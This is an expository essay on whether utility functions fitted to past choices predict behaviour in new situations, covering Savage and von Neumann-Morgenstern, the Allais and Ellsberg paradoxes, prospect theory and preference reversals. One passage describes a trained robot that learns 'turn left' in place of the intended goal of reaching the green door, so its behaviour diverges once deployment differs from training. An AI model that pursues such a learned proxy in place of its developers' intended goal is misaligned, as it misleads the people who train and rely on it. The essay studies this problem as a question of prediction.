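# Utility functions as descriptions of behaviour: why they fail to predict what people and AI systems do in new situations

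## What subjective expected utility theory says, and what describing behaviour with it would mean

Subjective expected utility theory (SEU) is a mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty. In the theory, a chooser gives each possible result of an option a number, called a utility, multiplies it by the probability they assign to that result, adds up these products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey outlined such a theory in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a version for gambles with known probabilities in 1944, and the statistician Leonard Savage published the version that economists and decision scientists know best in 1954.

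A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Economists estimate utility functions from people's choices, and AI researchers now also estimate them from the choices of trained systems. They usually want to predict choices they have not yet seen, such as which insurance a customer will buy next year or what an AI system will do outside the laboratory. Predicting behaviour in new situations is different from reproducing the behaviour used to estimate the function, and distinguishing the two requires some formal definitions.

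### States, acts and outcomes

The theory's three basic concepts are states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be, outside the chooser's control. An outcome is what the chooser ends up with. An act is an option that yields one outcome in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates them with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella and puts the probability of rain at 0.6.

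| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave it at home | wet (utility 0) | dry and unencumbered (utility 10) |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So a walker with these probabilities and utilities takes the umbrella. In general, for an act f,

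SEU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the chooser's probability for s, f(s) is the outcome of f in that state, and u is the utility function. The chooser prefers f to another act g exactly when SEU(f) is the larger number.

Both inputs depend on the person. P measures the walker's own confidence that it will rain, which may differ from the forecaster's. And u need not measure pleasure or self-interest. If someone would rather give money away than spend it on dinner, their utility function assigns a higher number to giving.

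The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the utilities were 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and unencumbered. The walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker leaves it. The choice changes because getting wet is now much less bad relative to the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Doubling all the original utilities and adding 3 gives expected utilities of 13 for taking the umbrella and 11 for leaving it, so the walker still takes it. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes a choice. Utility is therefore unique only up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and one person's utility of 10 cannot be meaningfully compared with another's.

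### What the theorems establish

The umbrella table starts with the numbers. A representation theorem starts instead with a chooser's preferences and proves that, if they obey certain axioms, there are numbers that reproduce them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries, meaning gambles with stated probabilities, such as a 30% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. It has four axioms:

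- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, likes C at least as well as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the chooser's ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it would spoil every gamble.
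- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

Independence is the most important of the four axioms. It implies that someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and a week at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and a week at home. The week at home is equally likely either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the chooser does.

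Outside casinos, few choices come with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. Even with good weather statistics, she has to judge how far they apply to that day. Savage (1972) dealt with such choices in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of the 1954 book. His seven postulates concern preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, with no probabilities given. From them he derived a single probability function that represents the chooser's beliefs and a utility function, unique up to scale and zero point, that represents her desires.

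Savage derives a person's probabilities from her preferences alone. Suppose someone can choose between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if it stays dry. If she bets on rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage made this the definition of "more likely", and several of his postulates ensure that the definition works. Her choice of bet must not depend on the size of the prize. The value of the prize must not depend on the state either, so an umbrella cannot be the prize, because it is worth more when it rains. A further postulate requires that she can divide the possible states finely enough for her "more likely than" judgements to yield numerical probabilities.

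Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence, states in which two acts have the same outcome should make no difference to the choice between them. For example, suppose two train tickets are both worthless if the drivers strike. A traveller who prefers the first ticket must still prefer it if the railway changes its terms so that both earn the same full refund in a strike. Many people violate this plausible-sounding principle in choices devised by Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961.

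Both theorems establish what follows if a chooser's preferences obey the axioms, but observation is needed to find out whether anyone's do. Savage's theorem also requires the chooser to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that no one could perform, such as one that yields a "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains. An experimenter sees perhaps a few dozen choices, so fitting a utility function to them assumes that the unseen preferences exist and follow the same pattern.

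### Advice, mental process or summary

People use the same formula for different purposes. The first is to advise choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Evidence that people choose otherwise does little to undermine this use, because advice can be good even when people ignore it.

Second, the theory can be used as a claim about mental processes. On this reading, the walker has degrees of confidence and strengths of desire in her head, and her choice results from combining them roughly as the formula does. Psychological evidence about how she decided, as well as the decision itself, would then count for or against the theory.

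The third is the as-if reading, on which a utility function summarises choices without claiming anything about what goes on inside the chooser. In the same way, a physicist's equations can predict a billiards player's shot even if the player doesn't solve any equations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in this form: an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function.

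Researchers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, have tended to adopt both the descriptive and the advisory uses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates them into two theses. One is that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The other is that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility. Someone could accept either thesis and reject the other, and only the first matters for predicting what people or machines will do.

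If utilities are real quantities in a person's mind, there is some reason to expect them to carry over to new situations. The as-if reading makes the more modest claim that utilities only summarise what she has chosen so far, so the expectation that her next choice will follow the same pattern needs other support. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices. Many economists instead follow "revealed preference" theory, which identifies preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. These economists can still make predictions, but they have to justify them by a record of successful predictions, since they make no claim about the mind.

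### Fit and transfer

Suppose an experimenter offers a volunteer $50 for certain, or a lottery that pays $100 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The experimenter raises the probability until the volunteer no longer cares which she gets, and this happens at 70%. Since scale and zero point are free, set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

u($50) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

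The experimenter now offers the volunteer a new choice between an 80% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the theory predicts that she will choose the first lottery. This prediction could turn out to be wrong. A person who maximised her average winnings would choose the second lottery, because it is worth $50 on average and the first is worth $40.

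The prediction depends on three things staying the same between the two questions. The first is how much the volunteer values $50 relative to nothing and to $100. A large win in between could change this, because money generally matters less to people who have more of it. The second is how she weighs probabilities, so that 80% counts as 0.8 just as 70% counted as 0.7. If reducing the chance of getting $50 from certainty to 80% lowers its value to her by more than a fifth, the calculation will be wrong. The third is what "nothing" means to her. In the first question, winning nothing meant having passed up a certain $50, which may hurt in a way that losing the second gamble does not. The single indifference that produced the 0.7 provides no evidence about whether any of these conditions holds.

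Fit is how well a model reproduces the choices used to estimate it, or further choices of the same kind. Here the model reproduces the first answer perfectly, but one free number can always match one answer, so the match is no evidence for the model. A proper test of fit would offer choices between many sure sums and many lotteries, and leave some of the answers out of the estimation. Transfer is how well a model estimated in one setting predicts choices in a different one. The volunteer's second question is a small test of transfer, since it removes the sure sum. Asking her about insurance on a $50 bicycle would test transfer to a setting that differs more from the first.

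Longer steps usually need extra assumptions, which are easy to overlook. The 0.7 implies nothing about the utility of $25 until someone assumes a shape for the utility curve. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses a common one, u(z) = z^α, where z is a sum of money and α is a single adjustable number. If we measure money in units of $100, the volunteer's answer makes α about 0.51 and the utility of $25 about 0.49, but that second figure depends as much on the assumed curve as on her answer. The same paper tested the model's fit by measuring how well it predicts certainty equivalents, the sure sums that people treat as worth exactly as much as given lotteries. The model predicted them better than the lotteries' average payouts did. Cumulative prospect theory, a rival that adjusts the probabilities as well as the payoffs, improved on the average payout by more but still fell well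 short of perfect prediction.

Economists who study transfer have varied both the people and the questions. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) estimates models on one pool of subjects and measures their errors on another. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) keeps the same subjects and moves from lotteries over gains to lotteries over losses. It considers either broadening the theory to cover both, which trades accuracy on gains against accuracy on losses, or adding a second theory made for losses. The second theory may fit very well, but that would be little evidence that anything learned from the gains had carried over.

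The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem when it arises for AI systems meant to serve people. People care about far more than they can show in their actions, so a system that learns their values from behaviour has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He thinks a system could solve this by inferring some values from other values as well as from behaviour, and that the habit of writing values down as simple utility functions has obscured this solution.

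### Policies, rewards and generalisation

Besides a utility function, one might describe a trained AI system's policy, the reward function used to train it, or its generalisation. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next word or fragment of a word. A reward function is the rule developers use to score actions during training. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, the reward function assigns the action a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. Generalisation is how the trained system behaves in situations unlike those of its training.

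Developers train a system to score well on a reward function, but Levine warns that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its effective utility, especially where deployment differs from training. For example, suppose a robot earns reward for reaching a green door, and the green door is on the left in every training room. A policy of heading for green doors and a policy of turning left earn identical scores, so the training algorithm has no basis in the scores for favouring one over the other. If the green door is then moved to the right, only the first policy takes the robot to it. An observer who had fitted the utility function "wants the green door" to the robot's training record would have had a perfect fit, but would have made a wrong prediction if the robot had learned to turn left.

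Levine's thermostat is a related example that involves no training. A thermostat switches its output on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In an ordinary house, a utility function that peaks at 20°C accounts for everything it does. If someone connects the output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, each drop in temperature brings on more cooling, and the room keeps getting colder. Anyone who knew the thermostat's policy, which has not changed, could have predicted this, but someone who knew only the utility function would have expected the room to stay at 20°C.

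SEU can still describe the thermostat after the wiring changes if we attribute a false belief to it, and say it acts as if it were certain that its output still runs a heater. But the prediction then depends on that belief as much as on the utility function, and the original record of a comfortable room did not show whether the belief would change when the wiring did.

### False or empty

SEU can fail to describe a chooser in two ways. In its strict form, the outcomes are fixed in advance (sums of money, say), the probabilities are the stated ones or at least obey the probability axioms, and the utilities stay the same from one choice to the next. This form rules out some patterns of choice, so it can be false. If the volunteer takes the 50% chance of $100, either one of the conditions on the earlier prediction failed or she made a mistake. If she kept choosing this way, the strict theory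 would be wrong about her. It could still be useful, since a theory that is wrong in detail may predict better than the alternatives, but we would have to measure how much better.

Under the loose form, the analyst can always explain away a choice that seems to contradict the theory. She can let the volunteer's utilities change between the two questions, or treat "nothing, after turning down a sure $50" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", with a different utility. Such repairs are sometimes correct, because people do feel regret and change their minds, but they become a problem when nothing limits them. Completeness is a small example. If a preference is a judgement, completeness is a substantial claim and quite possibly false, since a person may have no view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. If a preference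 is whatever a person chooses, completeness holds automatically whenever the person has to choose, so it excludes no behaviour. If the rest of the theory is treated the same way, the analyst can find utilities to fit whichever lottery the volunteer takes, and so could not have predicted her choice.

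## Allais and Ellsberg: choices that no probabilities and utilities reproduce

Showing that someone fails to maximise expected utility requires a set of choices that no combination of probabilities and utility function could produce. A single odd choice is not enough, because it may only reflect an unusual utility function. The French economist Maurice Allais published such a set of choices in 1953, and Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published another in 1961.

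### Allais's two choices

Allais asked his readers to imagine two separate decisions, with prizes in francs. One is between these lotteries:

- A: 100 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The other is between these:

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

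Many people choose A and D. A makes them rich for certain, and even a 1% risk of losing that money seems foolish. They will probably win nothing with either C or D, but the chances of winning are almost equal and D's prize is five times as large.

Let u(0), u(100) and u(500) be the utilities of the three outcomes, in millions of francs. Choosing A over B implies

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

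Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C implies

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

The two results contradict each other. The derivation holds for any utility function, even one that doesn't increase with money, so no degree of caution or wealth can account for choosing A and D. An expected-utility maximiser who is cautious enough to choose A over B must also choose C over D.

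Savage showed where the conflict comes from by treating the lotteries as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes here in millions of francs.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the sure-thing principle they should make no difference to either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. If one of those eleven is drawn, both decisions are between 100 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. The decisions differ only in what the chooser gets the other 89% of the time, so anyone who chooses A and D violates both the sure-thing principle and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

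Allais thought the choices were reasonable because he believed the possible results of a lottery can affect one another's value. Winning nothing, in his view, is worse for someone who could have had 100 million for certain. Counting that disappointment as part of the outcome would make the choices consistent with expected utility theory, but the theory might then fit any choice and so predict nothing.

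### Ellsberg's urn

Unlike Allais, Ellsberg left some probabilities unstated. His urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the chooser can bet on its colour.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

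People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

Set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, so that the expected utility of each bet is simply the probability of winning it. Preferring red to black then implies

P(red) > P(black).

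Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and so P(black) > P(red). Red would have to be both more and less probable than black. Changing the utilities doesn't help, because there are only two outcomes and all that matters is that the chooser would rather have $100 than nothing.

These choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since a yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair. Allais's choosers accept the stated probabilities, but no utility function fits their choices. In Ellsberg's case, no assignment of probabilities to the colours fits, because under Savage's definition of "more likely", which is based on how people bet, the choosers think red more likely than black and also black more likely than red. This does not bear on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as given.

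Someone who suspects the experimenter of cheating might have a consistent reason for the pattern. She may expect few black balls when offered a bet on black, and few yellow ones when offered a bet on red or yellow. Her probabilities then differ between the two decisions, and each choice maximises expected utility given her probabilities at the time. But an observer predicting her next bet would need to know how each new offer changes her suspicions.

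### How often people choose this way

Both problems began as thought experiments. Allais put questions of this kind to economists at a conference in Paris in 1952, and early experimenters mostly repeated his design, replacing his imaginary francs with imaginary dollars.

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a version with much smaller imaginary prizes, in Israeli pounds, when a typical Israeli household had a monthly income of about 3,000 pounds. Of 72 people, 82% preferred 2,400 pounds for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options. Now 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400, so at least 65% of the group must have made both choices.

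In 2019 researchers put 17 of the 1979 questions, including this pair, to 4,098 people in 19 countries, scaling the imaginary sums to local incomes. Preferences shifted between the two Allais questions in the original direction in every country. Across all 17 questions, 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions replicated when the researchers pooled the countries. However, about three-quarters of the effects on single questions were smaller than in 1979.

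Those studies used imaginary money. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies, many with real payments, and concluded that the effect is fragile. The table gives some of the rates they collected, from experiments by John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016).

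| Experiment | People | Consistent with expected utility | A and D (Allais's pattern) | B and C (the reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk: imaginary millions | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk: imaginary millions, lotteries laid out in steps | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Conlisk: small real prizes | 49 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller: Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
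| Huck and Müller: Dutch public, small real prizes | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Huck and Müller: students, small real prizes | 74 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Baillon and colleagues: small real prizes, similar chances of the best and worst results | 155 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Allais's pattern is most common when the prizes are huge and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter presents each lottery as a plain list of probabilities. In Blavatskyy and colleagues' statistical model, the plain list raises the chance of seeing the pattern by about 13 percentage points compared with a lottery laid out in steps or as frequencies. Real payment lowers the chance by about 10 points, but this estimate is no longer statistically significant once the model allows for similarities between results from the same research team.

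Choosing B and C violates independence, just as choosing A and D does. If people who maximise expected utility sometimes slip, and slip equally often in both questions, about as many will choose B and C as A and D. Conlisk's 44% against 7% is far too lopsided for that, and so is the result of Baillon and colleagues, which leans the opposite way. Only 41% of people in the Baillon experiment chose consistently, so calling the Allais effect fragile is not a general defence of expected utility. The theory predicts choices well in some designs and badly in others, and the direction of its errors also depends on the design.

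### Theories that allow these patterns

Economists and psychologists responded by building theories that permit the common choices. For Allais, the main idea is that people do not treat probabilities at face value. Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin published in 1982, gives each outcome a weight that depends on its probability and on its rank among the possible outcomes. Order the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of the lottery is

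V = Σ πᵢ × u(xᵢ), where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The weight on an outcome is w(q) − w(r), where q is the chance of doing at least as well as that outcome and r is the chance of doing strictly better. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Kahneman and Tversky's own theory is prospect theory. It treats outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Their 1979 version weighted each probability separately, but the 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, adopted weights based on rank. For gains, it uses

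w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at about 0.61 for gains, and a utility curve of u(z) = z^0.88. With that γ, w(0.33) = 0.334, w(0.34) = 0.339 and w(0.99) = 0.912. Raising a chance from 33% to 34% therefore adds only 0.005 to the weight, while raising it from 99% to certainty adds 0.088.

These numbers reproduce the 1979 choices. If the utility of 2,400 pounds is 1, the utility of 2,500 pounds is (2,500/2,400)^0.88, or 1.037.

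- 2,400 for certain has a value of 1.
- The lottery over 2,500, 2,400 and nothing has a value of 0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 1 = 0.924, so the sure sum wins.
- A 34% chance of 2,400 has a value of 0.339.
- A 33% chance of 2,500 has a value of 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346, so the larger prize wins.

The same numbers do not reproduce the choice of A and D in Allais's original example. The top prize is five times the middle one, so its utility is 5^0.88, or about 4.12, times as large. With w(0.10) = 0.186, lottery B has a value of 0.186 × 4.12 + (0.912 − 0.186) × 1, or about 1.49, against 1 for the certain 100 million. The formula therefore predicts B and D, which is consistent with expected utility. To get A and D with this w, the utility of 500 million must be less than about 1.47 times that of 100 million. That may well be true of fortunes this size, but an estimate from ordinary sums would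 not show this.

This calculation also weakens some of the evidence for expected utility. In Huck and Müller's student experiment with small real prizes, the top prize was again five times the middle one, so prospect theory with its usual parameter values also predicts consistent choices. The 92% consistency there therefore doesn't favour expected utility over prospect theory. Both theories fail in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues. The risky lottery had a 20% chance of the top prize and a 25% chance of nothing, and the middle prize was about 0.4 times the top one. With the usual parameter values, prospect theory predicts that people will choose A over B, by 1 to about 0.89, and D over C, by about 0.58 to 0.40. Only 3% of people chose A and D, and 56% chose B and C.

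A similar caution applies to the 19-country replication, in which prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of answers and expected utility for 44%. A pair of questions like Allais's has four possible combinations of answers. Expected utility allows two of them, and prospect theory, with its parameters left open, allows three. Random answers would therefore fit expected utility half the time and prospect theory three-quarters of the time. Prospect theory still accounted for more pairs than it would have if people had answered at random, and expected utility for slightly fewer, but part of the gap between 91% and 44% exists because prospect theory allows more combinations.

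Ellsberg's choices need a different repair, since reweighting known probabilities leaves the unknown ones untouched. In maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, the chooser has a set of probability functions instead of one. She works out an act's expected utility under each of them, takes the lowest figure, and picks the act whose lowest figure is highest. Suppose she allows any mixture of black and yellow, so that P(black) may be anything from 0 to 2/3. With u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0:

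- The bet on red is worth 1/3 whatever the mixture.
- The bet on black is worth 0 at worst, if there are no black balls.
- The bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3 at worst, if there are no yellow balls.
- The bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 whatever the mixture.

She therefore bets on red in the first pair and on black or yellow in the second, as most people do. The contradiction disappears because she uses a different worst case for each uncertain bet. For a less pessimistic person, who thinks P(black) lies between 1/4 and 5/12, the bet on black is worth 1/4 at worst and the bet on red or yellow is worth 7/12 at worst. This person makes the same choices, so we cannot distinguish the two people by their answers to Ellsberg's two questions, though they would pay very different amounts for a bet on black.

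The set of probabilities may not be stable either. Craig Fox and Tversky reported in 1995 that people disliked unknown odds when they could compare a vague bet with a clear one, but that this dislike largely vanished when they judged the vague bet alone. Maxmin expected utility with a fixed set gives the vague bet the same low value in both cases.

### Are the violations mistakes?

Savage himself made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem. He changed his mind after thinking it through with the tickets, and described the change as correcting an error. On this view, people in the experiments choose before they have thought carefully, and the choices they would make on reflection still obey the axioms.

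Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this by asking people which rules they wanted to follow. They explained six axioms, including transitivity and independence, using coloured circles instead of formulas. Participants could endorse an axiom by having it applied to a relevant choice for them, with real money at stake, or they could make the choice themselves. They then chose among lotteries with prizes of up to $30, some designed to tempt them into violating the axioms. Finally, the experimenters showed participants any conflicts between the axioms they had endorsed and the lotteries they had chosen. Participants could change their lottery choices, withdraw their endorsements, do some of both or change nothing.

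Participants endorsed the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters proposed, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C over A. Participants endorsed these only about 10% of the time. When they learned that their lottery choices violated an axiom, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In just over a third, they changed neither.

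These are averages over six axioms, and Allais's choices violate only some of them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced the original results from the original data, then examined the axioms separately to see whether people revised choices that broke an axiom more readily than choices that broke its opposite. People did so for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that a lottery chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is removed. Bayle and colleagues found no such effect for independence, which is a different rule despite the similar name. Their new online experiment, with 451 people, confirmed the original findings but covered only the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

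Older evidence points the same way. Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people Savage's argument for independence in 1974, and Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse did so again fifty years later. Violations persisted both times. Both this method and Nielsen and Rehbeck's involve what *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) calls "education" or "preaching", which might exaggerate people's attachment to the axioms. That makes the poor results for independence more striking. But people who leave a violation alone have not necessarily thought it through and rejected the axiom. Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence is harder to apply than transitivity, and that some people may not see the conflict even when an experimenter points to it.

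Nielsen and Rehbeck's most important result for prediction is that, in the first round of lottery choices, people who had endorsed an axiom violated it about as often as people who had not. Even if every violation were a mistake by the chooser's own standards, a forecaster who assumed consistent choices would still mispredict what those people chose. Expected utility might describe what they would do after a patient explanation and a second chance, but people make most choices without either.

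### The same patterns without any risk

If the violations are mistakes, they might have little to do with risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with "mirrors", which are certain payments described in pieces so that they look like lotteries. The mirror of a lottery with a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value, and anyone who understands this one should value it at exactly $2.50.

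Participants nevertheless misvalued the mirrors much as people misvalue lotteries, giving too much weight to small percentages and too little to large ones. They also showed something like loss aversion when the payments involved no losses. The participants who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors also tended to show them with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes people make when an object is hard to value.

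Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu disputed this in a critique that they summarised in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*. About 75% of the participants made errors on questions that tested their understanding of the task. Those people gave erratic answers and often valued a plainly better option below a worse one. The remaining quarter tended to value mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Confusion alone can produce the original result, because random answers look like probability weighting when averaged across a group. People who name random sums between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is far above 10% of $25 and far below 90% of it.

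Oprea replied that the critics' conclusion depended on using medians, which he considered unstable and unrepresentative. Simonsohn (2025) defended the median in *"Complexity" 2*. In a further *Reply to Data Colada* (the blog where Simonsohn had published his criticisms), Oprea argued that removing the people who made errors changes the results much less than the median suggests, because the remaining mistakes still tend in the direction prospect theory describes. Both descriptions can be true. If just over half of a group value a mirror at exactly $2.50, the median is correct whatever the others answer. But the direction of the remaining mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks, because an answer to a $2.50 question can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

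The two sides also differ over what the experiment was meant to show. Data Colada presented the paper as a rejection of prospect theory and complained that it never explains how complexity would produce these particular patterns. In an earlier *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denied proposing that complexity should replace prospect theory. He pointed out that prospect theory has always been descriptive, and that researchers have long been ambivalent about what it describes.

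Whether a fitted weighting function can be used elsewhere depends on what it describes. If γ = 0.61 measures how people feel about risk, it should stay roughly the same when the same risks are laid out more clearly, but if it measures how badly people cope with a difficult layout, it should move towards 1. Conlisk's experiments give some support to the second possibility, since presenting the same gambles for imaginary millions in steps cut the share of people showing Allais's pattern from 44% to 11%. But 17% then made the reverse pair of choices, which less confusion alone would not explain.

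## Choices that change with how the question is put

People who make Allais's choices may still have a complete and stable ranking of lotteries. Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory each assign every lottery a single value, and an observer with good estimates of those values could predict the next choice. But if people rank two lotteries one way when they choose between them and the opposite way when they price them, no single value for each lottery can account for both rankings.

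Suppose a person values lotteries by some function V and prefers more money to less. The lowest price at which they would sell a lottery is the sum c that they value equally, so V(c) = V(lottery). If they choose one lottery over another, its V is higher, so their price for it must be higher too. This argument does not assume the independence axiom, and it holds however the person weights probabilities.

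### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had roughly equal average payouts. One bet in each pair, the P bet, offered a high probability of a modest win. The other, the $ bet, offered a smaller chance of a large win. For example:

- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
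- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

Participants first chose a bet from each pair and later priced every bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people (73%) reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the P bet, later setting a higher price on the $ bet. The table shows how often each kind of reversal occurred in the three experiments.

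| Experiment | People | After choosing the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | After choosing the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real payments | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers alone would not produce this asymmetry. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a person truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and that random slips sometimes flip the choice and sometimes flip the order of the prices. Let a be the share of cases in which people both choose the P bet and price it higher, and d the share in which they do both for the $ bet. Let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The slip rates then cancel out, leaving

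p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

People seem to attend to different features of a bet when choosing between bets than when pricing them. In the second experiment, the difference between the two possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose, but not the prices they set. The relative size of the two prizes predicted the prices but not the choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. This causes little error in the price of a 99% chance of $4, but leaves the price of a 33% chance of $16 far too high.

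One student in the third experiment chose a P bet over a $ bet three times but finally priced the P bet at 400 points and the $ bet at 550. If he acted on all his answers, an experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550, swap it for the P bet he preferred, buy that back for 400 and start again, gaining 150 points each time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people whose prices had contradicted their choices and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about such a money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

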